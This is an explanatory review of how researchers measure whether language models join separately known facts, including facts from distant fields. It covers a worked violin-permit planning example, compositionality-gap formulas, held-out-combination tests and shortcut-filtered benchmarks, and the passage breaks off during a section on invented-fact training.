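# Measuring whether language models join knowledge from unrelated fields when they plan

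## What does it mean to join knowledge from separate fields in a plan?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and produces text in reply to requests. When someone asks for a plan, such as a holiday itinerary or a laboratory schedule, the model may produce a good one by drawing on a similar plan in its training text, or by combining facts it learned separately, sometimes from largely unrelated fields. The difference matters because only a model that combines facts can produce plans that nobody has already written.

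The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a language model as a network of simple units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units so that the network makes fewer mistakes on its training text. To answer a request, the model runs the text through all the layers once. This run is called a forward pass, and it produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model adds the token to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

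Because the number of layers is fixed, a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, loosens this limit. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, explains that each written token gives the model another pass through every layer, which can draw on the earlier steps. Reasoning inside the network without written steps is called latent reasoning.

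Much of the research on joining facts uses short questions that require more than one fact to answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. One fact leads from Johansson to 1984, and another leads from 1984 to the United States. Each step is a hop. The year 1984 is the bridge, the intermediate result that connects the hops and that the question does not name. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation *r* as a function, so that *r*₀(*e*₀) = *e*₁, *r*₁(*e*₁) = *e*₂, and so on until a chain of *k* hops reaches the answer *e*ₖ. Every entity between *e*₀ and *e*ₖ is a bridge.

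Composition is joining separately known facts or skills to get a result that none of them gives alone. In cross-field composition, the facts come from fields that people seldom discuss together. A plan is a series of actions that leads from an initial state to a desired one. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes the solutions in one well-known planning benchmark this way. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.) One step in a plan can spoil another, a difficulty that the Olympics question lacks.

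### A violin in Oslo

Suppose that a violinist must play in Oslo on 30 March, in a year that is not a leap year, on an instrument that contains a protected wood. Suppose also that wildlife trade law requires a permit, which takes 30 days to get and which the violinist must have at departure. Because of the physics of wood, the instrument needs 2 days to acclimatise in Oslo before the concert. The journey takes 1 day. Working backwards from the concert gives the latest date for each step.

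| What must happen | Where the rule comes from | Time needed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violin arrives in Oslo | Physics of wood | 2 days before the concert | 28 March |
| The violin leaves home | Transport | 1 day before arrival | 27 March |
| The application goes in | Wildlife trade law | 30 days before departure | 25 February |

This is a chain of three hops from the concert date to the application date, and its bridges are 28 March and 27 March.

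Suppose a planner knows all of these rules but counts the 30 days back from the concert. The planner applies on 28 February, three days late, because the count leaves out the journey and the acclimatisation. The permit arrives on 30 March, when the violin should already have spent two days in Oslo. The planner failed to see that the law requires the permit by the departure date and that the wood's need to acclimatise makes that date earlier. This link is unlikely to appear in either a statute on wildlife trade or a textbook on timber.

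Language models can fail in a similar way. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can answer when X was born and who Y's closest friend is, but cannot answer in a single forward pass when Y's closest friend was born. In the paper's controlled experiments, this failure persisted even when the models got 97% of the single facts right. Researchers call this kind of shortfall the compositionality gap.

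Current models can work out the violin's dates, though. Given room to write, they can handle far longer chains. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports valid plans of more than 200 steps. The subtraction is easy if the request lists the three waiting times and what each one attaches to. The task is harder when the request is only "get this violin to Oslo in time for the concert" and the model must bring in permits and humidity unprompted.

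The waiting times and the permit rule are assumptions, because the real law is more complicated. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Pernambuco CITES Annotation #10 Implementation FAQs*, a musician can take a finished instrument or bow made of pernambuco, a Brazilian wood, abroad to perform without any papers under CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species. The revised rule took effect on 5 March 2026. Instruments containing Brazilian rosewood still need a permit for non-commercial travel, according to the League of American Orchestras' *CITES Protected Species Travel Tips*. Some owners can also get a passport-like certificate that lasts up to three years, so they would not have to wait for a permit before each trip. If the rules were not fixed in advance, a wrong date might mean only that the model had learned an old version of the law. The physics has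 a real basis too. *The influence of multi-layered varnishes on moisture protection and vibrational properties*, a laboratory study of violin wood, describes how the wood takes up moisture when humidity changes, with effects ranging from changes in dimension to cracking.

### Three routes to the same plan

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), a computer scientist at Arizona State University, distinguishes having planning knowledge from assembling it. The knowledge includes the available actions with their preconditions and effects, standard recipes, and past cases. Assembling it means turning it into a plan that someone can carry out, with steps that do not interfere with each other. Kambhampati adds that a planner who has already seen a closely matching case may not need to assemble anything.

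A model could reach 25 February in at least three ways. One is to recall the whole plan, perhaps from a touring checklist that an orchestra published for the same kind of instrument, with the same waiting times.

A model can also make the plan by filling in a remembered template. From visa guides and project schedules it can learn a general pattern, "start at the deadline and subtract each stage in turn", and then put in the permit, the journey and the acclimatisation. The facts still come from separate fields, but the model already has the pattern for combining them. The answer then depends heavily on which template the model has learned. "Count the official waiting time back from the event" is also a common pattern, and it gives 28 February.

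The remaining route is to compose the plan from separate facts. The model has no stored pattern linking them, so it has to infer from the facts themselves that the permit matters at departure and that the wood determines when the departure must happen.

The line between template and composition is blurry because any planner uses some general know-how, even if only subtraction. Evidence suggests that models rely heavily on such know-how. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as connection strengths), and ranked 5 million of their training documents by influence on particular answers. Their method estimates how much more or less likely an answer would become if a document counted for more in training. The 500 most influential documents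 contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but almost never contained the answer to simple mathematical problems. The influential documents for those problems tended to demonstrate a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding a slope, and the same documents influenced the answers to many problems of the same type.

Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' reasoning is unlike retrieval. That seems right as far as whole answers go, but applying one learned procedure to new numbers is very close to filling in a template. The tasks were also school mathematics, where nothing requires a link between distant subjects. A later experiment points the same way: in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026)

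, models gained more from written procedures than from written facts, across tasks and model families.

### Why the finished plan does not settle the matter

A language model could produce "Apply by 25 February" by joining separate facts or by recalling the answer, and the text would be the same. Kambhampati compares this problem to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first time an interviewer asked it, the answer may have shown something about how the candidate reasoned. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has been trained on more of those lists than any candidate has read.

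Luck and caution also make it harder to tell whether a model has joined knowledge from separate fields. A model that habitually tells everyone to apply for permits two months ahead would get the violin to Oslo without joining any knowledge.

A model's chain of thought is only limited evidence of how it made a plan. Pan and colleagues review evidence that the written steps often don't match how a model got its answer. Models given the correct answer as a hint often write a derivation that never mentions it, and some correct a mistake internally while the written steps still contain it. So a chain of thought that discusses both humidity and permits shows that the model had those facts available, but the model may not have used them to choose the date.

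Researchers can instead change the task so that memory helps less. Kambhampati's group replaced the meaningful names in planning puzzles, a technique called obfuscation, and GPT-4's scores collapsed, which Kambhampati read as a sign of retrieval rather than planning. That conclusion applied to models of the time. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well on renamed puzzles as on the originals. But in its written reasoning, the model identified some of the original puzzles from their structure alone, so even a disguised task may not rule out help from memory.

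### What "unrelated" can mean

To test cross-field composition, researchers also need a way to decide whether two fields are far apart. They have used several methods, which sometimes give different results.

One approach is to count how often things appear together in text. Yang and colleagues could not inspect the training data of most models, so they searched a substitute collection of about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first and last items never appeared in the same document. This guards against shortcuts, which reach the right answer without the intended steps. The Johansson question allows a shortcut because her name appears so often near "United States" that a model could answer correctly without recalling the year 1984.

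The idea is older than language models. From 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson looked for pairs of medical literatures that he called "complementary but disjoint". Bekhuis (2006) explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that one literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and nothing published connects A with C. Swanson's first case used blood viscosity to link fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, patients with Raynaud's tend to have high blood viscosity, and fish oil contains a fatty acid that helps to lower it. Swanson found a similar path between magnesium and migraine. Both links were only hypotheses at first, but clinical researchers have since confirmed much of this work.

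Still, two things that never appear together in text need not come from distant fields. Yang and colleagues kept 7,232 questions, and well over half of them ask who won something, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year a particular person was born. The person and the winner may never be mentioned together, but the birth year and the winner are both ordinary general knowledge.

The distance between fields can also be measured with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *XDomainBench*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged the embeddings of sample questions from each of 20 scientific fields and compared the averages by cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, this is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction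 and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then combined the fields that were closest to each other, because they wanted realistic interdisciplinary problems. That is a sensible choice for a science benchmark, but it leaves out combinations of distant fields.

The simplest way to decide whether fields are separate is to go by the names of disciplines. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) labels its questions by main discipline, such as biology, chemistry or materials science. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 38.6% on questions within one main discipline and 32.0% on questions that spanned several. But when questions were grouped by the finer subdiscipline labels, accuracy was almost the same for those with one label (39.5%) and those with two (39.3%). Whether models appear to do worse on questions that cross fields can therefore depend on where the labeller draws the boundaries.

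The violin example shows how the measures can give different results. Law and materials physics are separate disciplines on any list. But text that mentions violin bows and trade permits together is easy to find, since the Fish and Wildlife Service publishes pages of it, and the study of varnishes discusses musicians in concert halls. Text that connects the waiting time for a permit with the time that wood needs to settle is probably rare.

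### What existing tests isolate

Most existing tests measure only one part of the ability. Multi-hop questions test whether a model can join facts, but their wording lays out the steps, such as finding a birth year and then an Olympic host. Formal planning benchmarks test whether a model can put steps in a workable order, but they usually supply all the rules, so the model needs no knowledge of its own. Exams that span disciplines require broad knowledge, but a wrong answer may come from a missing fact as easily as from a failure to join two known ones. Gong and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier science benchmarks, most of which either stay within a single field or use isolated one-shot questions. *NatureBench* (2026), which uses research tasks from published papers, is closer to real work, though only 15 of the 90 tasks in its comparison draw on more than one discipline. The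 bare request to get a violin to Oslo would require all of these abilities at once, and the model would first have to notice that wildlife law and the physics of wood are relevant to a concert.

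## How is the gap between knowing the parts and joining them calculated?

A model may give the wrong date for the violin's permit because it hasn't learned the permit rule, or because it has learned the rule but fails to connect it with the journey. To tell these causes apart, researchers ask about each fact separately and then ask the question that joins them. They calculate the compositionality gap with one of two formulas, which can give very different numbers for the same answers.

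### Where the measure came from

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on Compositional Celebrities, a set of two-hop questions that they built from templates. In one template, which *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reproduces, the answer is the calling code of a celebrity's birthplace. In others, it is the capital or the currency. The country is the bridge between the two hops. Many texts give a celebrity's birthplace or a country's calling code, but few are likely to give both, so a model can rarely have learned the answer as a single fact.

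Larger GPT-3 models improved faster on single facts than on questions that joined facts, so the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Press and colleagues also wrote 125 two-hop questions by hand and called the set Bamboogle. *ARBOR* (2026) explains that they wanted questions a search engine would struggle to answer directly, although Wikipedia has the evidence for each one. Researchers still use Bamboogle to test models that look things up over several steps.

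To narrow the gap, Press and colleagues proposed self-ask prompting, in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. For the Olympics question, it would first ask when Johansson was born and then which country hosted the 1984 Games. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead. Self-ask is a structured form of chain-of-thought prompting, which other researchers introduced in the same year. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-3's accuracy on grade school maths problems from 15.6% to 46.9%.

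The finding about model size has only partly held up. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. It was also smaller in models that reason before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, compared with 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 had a gap of 41%, compared with 31% for its reasoning model R1. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

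### Two formulas that can disagree

Khandelwal and Pavlick take the questions whose parts a model answers correctly and calculate how often it gets the joined question wrong. This is the conditional gap:

conditional gap = (number with both parts right and the joined answer wrong) ÷ (number with both parts right)

Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCoMa*, a study of tasks that mix everyday knowledge with arithmetic, subtract one share of all the questions from another. This is the subtraction gap:

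subtraction gap = (share with both parts right) − (share with the joined answer right)

Alazraki and colleagues also ran Bamboogle on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model got both parts right for 84 of the 125 questions (67.2%) and the joined question right for 89 (71.2%), so the subtraction gap is minus 4 points. The conditional gap can't be negative, because it is the share of the 84 cases in which the model got the joined question wrong. The two totals only narrow it to between 0% and 43%. It is 0% if the model got the joined question right in all 84 cases, and 43% if it got it right in only 48 of them and in all 41 other cases.

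The subtraction gap can go below zero because it gives credit for correct joined answers even when the model missed a part. At least 5 of the 89 correct answers were of this kind. The model may have guessed, taken a shortcut, or recalled a fact in one wording but not in another. Such answers cancel out real failures to join:

subtraction gap = (share with both parts right × conditional gap) − (share with a part wrong and the joined answer right)

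Lucky guesses are less of a worry when there are many possible bridges. Karmim and colleagues, for example, drew their bridges from 100,000 individuals.

The two formulas also give different results for Bamboogle as a whole. Alazraki and colleagues tested 16 models, which on average got both parts right for 53% of questions and the joined answer right for 52%. They call this 1-point gap negligible. But they also report that the models had got both parts right in 19% of their failures on joined questions. Since models failed 48% of the joined questions, about 9% of all questions were failures to join known facts. Dividing 9% by 53% gives a conditional gap of 17%, which is approximate because the published figures are averages over models. The same results can therefore support saying either that the gap has almost gone or that models fail to join about one pair of known facts in six.

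### Long chains lose accuracy anyway

A plain drop in accuracy is a worse guide than either formula, because accuracy can fall even when the model has no trouble joining the steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual calculation, in which a model with a chance *p* of getting each step right has a chance *p*ᵗ of completing *t* steps without a mistake. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and joining the steps adds no errors, its accuracy over 20 steps is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which is a drop of 31 points.

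The two formulas remove this effect to different degrees, depending on why the model misses 2% of steps.

| Why the model misses 2% of steps | Drop in accuracy over 20 steps | Conditional gap | Subtraction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never knew those facts | 31 points | 0% | 0 points |
| It slips at random | 31 points | 33% | 0 points |

When errors are random slips, a model that has answered all 20 parts correctly on their own has only a 67% chance of getting them all right again inside the chain. The conditional gap counts the other 33% as failures to join. The subtraction gap does not count these slips, because the model is just as likely to slip on 20 separate questions as on 20 steps of a chain.

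In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that language models may have built-in limits because their errors compound from step to step. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two adjacent ones. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of 3-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training set but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every intermediate step.

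Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match parts of a calculation to parts they have seen, and do not learn the general procedure. They found that the partial calculations in problems the model solved appeared more often in the training data than those in problems it got wrong. This is only a correlation, and common calculations may simply be easier. They also checked correct answers to multiplication problems of a size left out of training. The working contained at least one mistake in 82.3% of these, which suggests that the model remembered some of the answers.

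Their error model covers tasks that apply the same operation again and again. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let *c* be the highest chance that a wrong result becomes right again by luck. If *s*ₙ is the chance that the result is right after *n* steps, then

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

The first term covers a correct result that stays correct, and the second covers a wrong result that is corrected by chance. As the chain gets longer, the upper limit on accuracy falls exponentially towards *c*/(*c* + ε), which is about 5% when ε is 2% and *c* is 0.1%. The argument depends heavily on *c* being small. With the same ε, a model that checks its work and repairs 18% of its wrong results at each step would have an upper limit that approaches 90%.

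Later reasoning models weakened the case for a built-in limit. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words from the list came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its error rate was not constant, contrary to the simple formula's assumption. Models, even very large ones, made more mistakes after the researchers planted errors in their earlier answers.

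Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. This shows that a model can reliably repeat a simple step many times, but not that it can find a link between distant facts.

### Unstable knowledge of the parts

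Random slips can make a conditional gap too high, and so can a model that gives the right date for an event once but a wrong one when the wording changes. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to screen out such cases with two checks. The facts were 79 dates of historical events, such as the invention of the telephone. A question counted only if the model got each fact in it right in all four wordings and then answered each sub-question correctly on its own. The residual failure rate, which is the conditional gap with a stricter test of knowledge, is |*E*|/|*G*|, where *G* is the set of questions that passed both checks and *E* is the set of those that the model still got wrong.

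The stricter test removed 15–44% of the questions that had passed the sub-question check alone. Without it, the failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher.

In the 390 joined questions, a model must put events in order, pick an event that came after another, or pick one that fell between two others. Yu and colleagues describe these questions as chains with depths from 2 to 11. Depth here is roughly the number of facts to compare, not the number of hops, because a model can look up four dates in any order before sorting them.

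The researchers tested open models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. Models trained only to predict text gave stable answers less than 15% of the time, so almost none of their questions passed. Three models with further training gave stable answers 88% to 90% of the time, but on two-fact questions Qwen3-8B failed 0% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 12% and DeepHermes-3 47%. Qwen3-8B was trained with rewards for correct final answers, and DeepHermes-3 was trained to imitate written reasoning. At a depth of 6, every model failed on at least 67% of the questions that passed.

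The 47-point difference at depth 2 comes from very few questions. DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19, and Qwen3-8B failed none of 17. On a larger set of 360 short questions, DeepHermes-3 failed only 16.4% and Qwen3-8B again failed none. In a pilot that added scientific facts, the two were almost level, at 24% and 21%.

A training experiment gives firmer evidence that joining can improve separately from knowledge. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on joined questions and rewarded it for correct final answers. The model's knowledge of the single facts barely changed, but its failure rate fell sharply.

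| Depths in the training questions | Failure at depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training at depths up to 6 barely improved results at depth 8. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found better transfer on general-knowledge questions, where training on 2-hop and 3-hop questions also raised accuracy on 4-hop ones. But this gain was in plain accuracy, so some of it could have come from better answers to the single hops.

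In *Composition Collapse*, Qwen3-8B also failed less often when it could reason at length instead of in the one to four sentences the usual prompt allowed. Its failure rate at depth 8 fell from 92.3% to 23.1%, though this comparison used only about a dozen questions.

All of these failure rates are probably too high. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and one researcher checked 225 of its decisions. Gemini had accepted only 57% of the answers that the researcher judged correct. Some questions also have more than one correct answer. One in the pilot asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3-8B correctly answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight, but the answer key lists the Cuban Missile Crisis, so this counted as a failure to join known facts. A sample question from the main set asks which event happened between the end of the First World War and the moon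 landing, and its options include both the Cuban Missile Crisis and the discovery of penicillin, which are both correct.

### A case from chemistry

Both formulas need a model's answers to the parts of each question, and many benchmarks do not report those answers. In *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) built ChemComp, a set of 1,188 multi-hop questions from recent chemistry papers. They found that models still made mistakes when given all the relevant text.

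An earlier version of the paper, by Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025), gives detailed results for 971 questions with one to four hops. The researchers used language models and other software to extract chemicals and their relations from texts and connect them in a graph. To create questions, they followed paths through the graph, taking each link from a different text. One path goes from carbon dioxide to formic acid to carbonylation reactions, which usually need toxic carbon monoxide. The question for this path describes formic acid without naming it and asks which process uses it as a safer substitute.

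From memory alone, the best of 13 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, answered 48% of the questions correctly. With the source texts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning scored 84%, up from 46% without them. Much of the difficulty therefore came from missing knowledge. The remaining 16% can include misread passages, bad questions and grading errors, so it is not a compositionality gap. With the texts supplied, models did somewhat better on one-hop questions than on multi-hop ones, which suggests that joining facts adds some difficulty. But the reasoning models did about equally well on two, three and four hops. The researchers also dropped every question that all the models got wrong, which raises the scores.

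The software had already written a separate question for each hop, so the researchers could have calculated a conditional gap, but they reported overall accuracy instead. *ChemInsight* (2026), a newer chemistry benchmark, has 203 multi-step questions and a separate set of 50 single-step ones. The single-step set can show which basic skills a model lacks, but it does not test the parts of each multi-step question, so neither formula applies. Both benchmarks cover only chemistry, so neither tests whether models join knowledge from different fields.

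### What a reported gap needs to state

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found what they call a composition gap on 33–48% of 354 maths problems, depending on the model. On these problems, the model solved every intermediate step the researchers tested but never solved the whole problem, even when given a list of the steps and their answers.

Several details make it unclear how much of this result reflects a failure to join known parts. The percentages are shares of all the problems, so they match neither formula. A step counted as solved if the model got it right in at least one of eight attempts, a much weaker test than requiring correct answers to all four wordings. The researchers did not test the final step on its own, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem, so some of the failures may have occurred there. They also chose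 problems that already showed a gap in one of the models, Qwen3-8B-Base, which had solved each tested step at least once but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts. After the researchers removed apparent grading and format errors, the range fell to 24–37%.

The wording of the questions can also change the gap. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered both parts of all 20 two-hop questions correctly. It got 12 of the joined questions right in one phrasing and 14 in another, so whichever formula one uses, its gap was 40% in the first phrasing and 30% in the second.

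Anyone who reports a gap should state the formula, the number of questions whose parts the model got right, and how many times and in how many wordings they tested each part. They should also state how they chose the questions, how much written reasoning they allowed and how often the grader made mistakes. For long chains, they should include the accuracy that random slips alone would produce. It would help most to publish how many joined answers were right and how many were wrong when the model knew all the parts, and the same two counts when it missed at least one. For Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, those four counts would replace the range of 0% to 43% with a single number.

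## How can recall be told apart from new composition?

A model can answer both parts of a question and the full question correctly without combining the parts. The full answer may have appeared in its training data, or the model may have guessed the most common answer. To rule this out, researchers keep certain combinations out of the training data, discard questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, train models on invented facts, or write the entire training text themselves.

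### Holding back combinations

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni used some of the commands to train recurrent networks, an older type of neural network that reads a command word by word, and tested the networks on the rest. When they split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the new ones right.

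The result was very different when the networks saw "jump" only on its own during training, along with combinations of other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network then got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because commands such as "walk left" also produce the left-turn action, so the networks had seen that action, unlike the jump action, in many combinations.

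Lake and Baroni then added training commands that combined "jump" with other words. Adding eight raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner that had worked out what "twice" means would not need so many examples for each new verb.

SCAN's designers chose by hand which combinations to hold back from training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure how new a test's combinations are. They applied it to CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 questions, many of them about films, that a model must translate into database queries. They call the elements of a question atoms and the combinations compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"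 The atoms (the names, the verb and the question pattern) are all familiar, but the compound is new.

Software generated every question from a fixed list of rules, so the researchers could count how often each rule (an atom) and each combination of rules (a compound) occurred. They compared the training and test sets with this formula:

divergence = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖᵅ *q*ₖ¹⁻ᵅ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ is its share in the test set. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no items in common. For atoms, α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, so the divergence depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose a compound makes up 10% of the test set but only 0.1% of the training set. With α at 0.1, it adds 63% as much to the measured similarity as it would if its training share were also 10%, compared with 10%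 as much when α is 0.5.

A search procedure then assigned questions to the two sets so that atom divergence stayed at or below 0.02 while compound divergence rose to about 0.7. Three types of network scored 97% to 99% when the researchers split the questions at random, but only 15% to 19% on these harder splits. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in question length between the two sets explained only 11% to 22%.

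Researchers still use both tests to study language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by training them further on examples of the task. The models averaged 79% to 84% on CFQ's hard splits, but scored only 12% to 23% on a version of SCAN that requires longer action sequences than those in training. The best recurrent network had scored 20.8% on that version.

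Larger gains on SCAN came from changing the procedure. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports 99.7% accuracy from only 14 examples with least-to-most prompting, in which a model breaks a command into simpler parts and solves them in turn. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached 16%. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), other systems scored almost perfectly with extra training data or specialized architectures.

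A high score also means less for a language model than it did for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses text from all over the web. That text includes "jump twice" in ordinary English and, since both data sets are public, may include the test itself, a problem called contamination. The researchers hold the combinations back only from the fine-tuning examples. Some doubted the test from the start, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

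Even without contamination, a new combination can differ very little from what a model saw in training. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on many small artificial languages, each with its own hidden rules, to work out a new language from 14 examples. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, scored 95.2% on the standard test. But 178 of the 200 test languages used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training, and only one contained a form that was absent from training.

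When Willkomm and colleagues varied the questions, accuracy fell from 98.4% on inputs of two symbols to 64.5% on inputs of eight, although both lengths appeared in both training and test. The transformer also failed on a two-rule chain after answering both of its parts correctly. It handled new pairings of familiar rule parts, but not a rule with one unfamiliar property, even when the examples demonstrated it just as often. The networks were small, but the result shows how a model can score well by filling in a familiar template, even on a test that excludes every exact combination seen in training.

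### Discarding questions with shortcuts

Tests of real-world knowledge need a different control, because researchers usually cannot choose what a large language model is trained on. They can only discard questions whose answers the model may have learned directly.

Press and colleagues assumed that few texts would mention both the celebrity and the answer in a Compositional Celebrities question. Yang and colleagues checked this in an open collection of training documents. The celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the questions, and for 100% of those about capitals. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model joined two facts, although a shared document does not prove that the model learned a direct link.

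Yang and colleagues filtered their questions with their own search of 4.8 billion documents and named the remaining set SOCRATES, for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They also removed questions whose bridge is obvious from a name, as the country is for the University of Washington. To find these, they asked two other language models to guess the country from the name alone.

To screen out lucky guesses, the researchers also gave each model the question with the name removed, so that it had to say which country hosted the Games in the year an unnamed person was born. If the model still answered correctly, they discarded that question for that model. They also discarded cases in which the model wrote the bridge before its answer. The final score is the share of joined questions a model got right among those whose parts it knew, which equals 100% minus the conditional gap.

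| Bridge between the two facts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

These were the best of the 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. When the researchers left out their precautions but kept the same mix of question types, average scores were about three times as high. Writing out its steps raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.6% to 92.8%.

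The overall scores without written steps depend heavily on the mix of questions. SOCRATES has 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge and only 166 with a country. The best models' success with countries was therefore measured on a small set of questions, most of which ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. The researchers also discarded country questions if Google found the first and last items together anywhere on the web. The scores of the five models with enough questions left fell by an average of only 3% of their value, so the success does not seem to come from documents that the original search missed.

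The filter cannot catch everything, because companies may train on private or machine-written text, and a document may describe a person without naming them. More importantly, the filter removes documents that link a particular university to a particular anthem, but a model could still have read thousands of sentences that link other universities or people to anthems through their countries. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on such sentences might explain the high scores for countries, but they did not test this. The data set is also public, so newer models may have trained on its questions.

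The researchers could check the training data of one model, OLMo 7B, because its developers had published every sequence in order. They looked for questions whose first and last items never appeared in the same sequence, and whose answers the model was unlikely to guess. In 110 cases, OLMo could recall both single facts at some point in training. In 13 of those, it also correctly answered the question that joined them at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it did so only after it could recall both facts. The sample is small, but it is good evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce some ability to join facts.

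### Teaching invented facts

Making up the facts is a more reliable way to prevent a model from remembering an answer, much as obfuscation disguises a familiar planning puzzle. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of two facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on the facts. The two facts in a chain always appeared in separate training examples, and each appeared in 30 wordings.

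For 450 of the chains, the training examples also included the joined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps, to train the models to join facts. For the other 243 chains, the models were trained only on the single facts, and the researchers kept the joined questions for the test.

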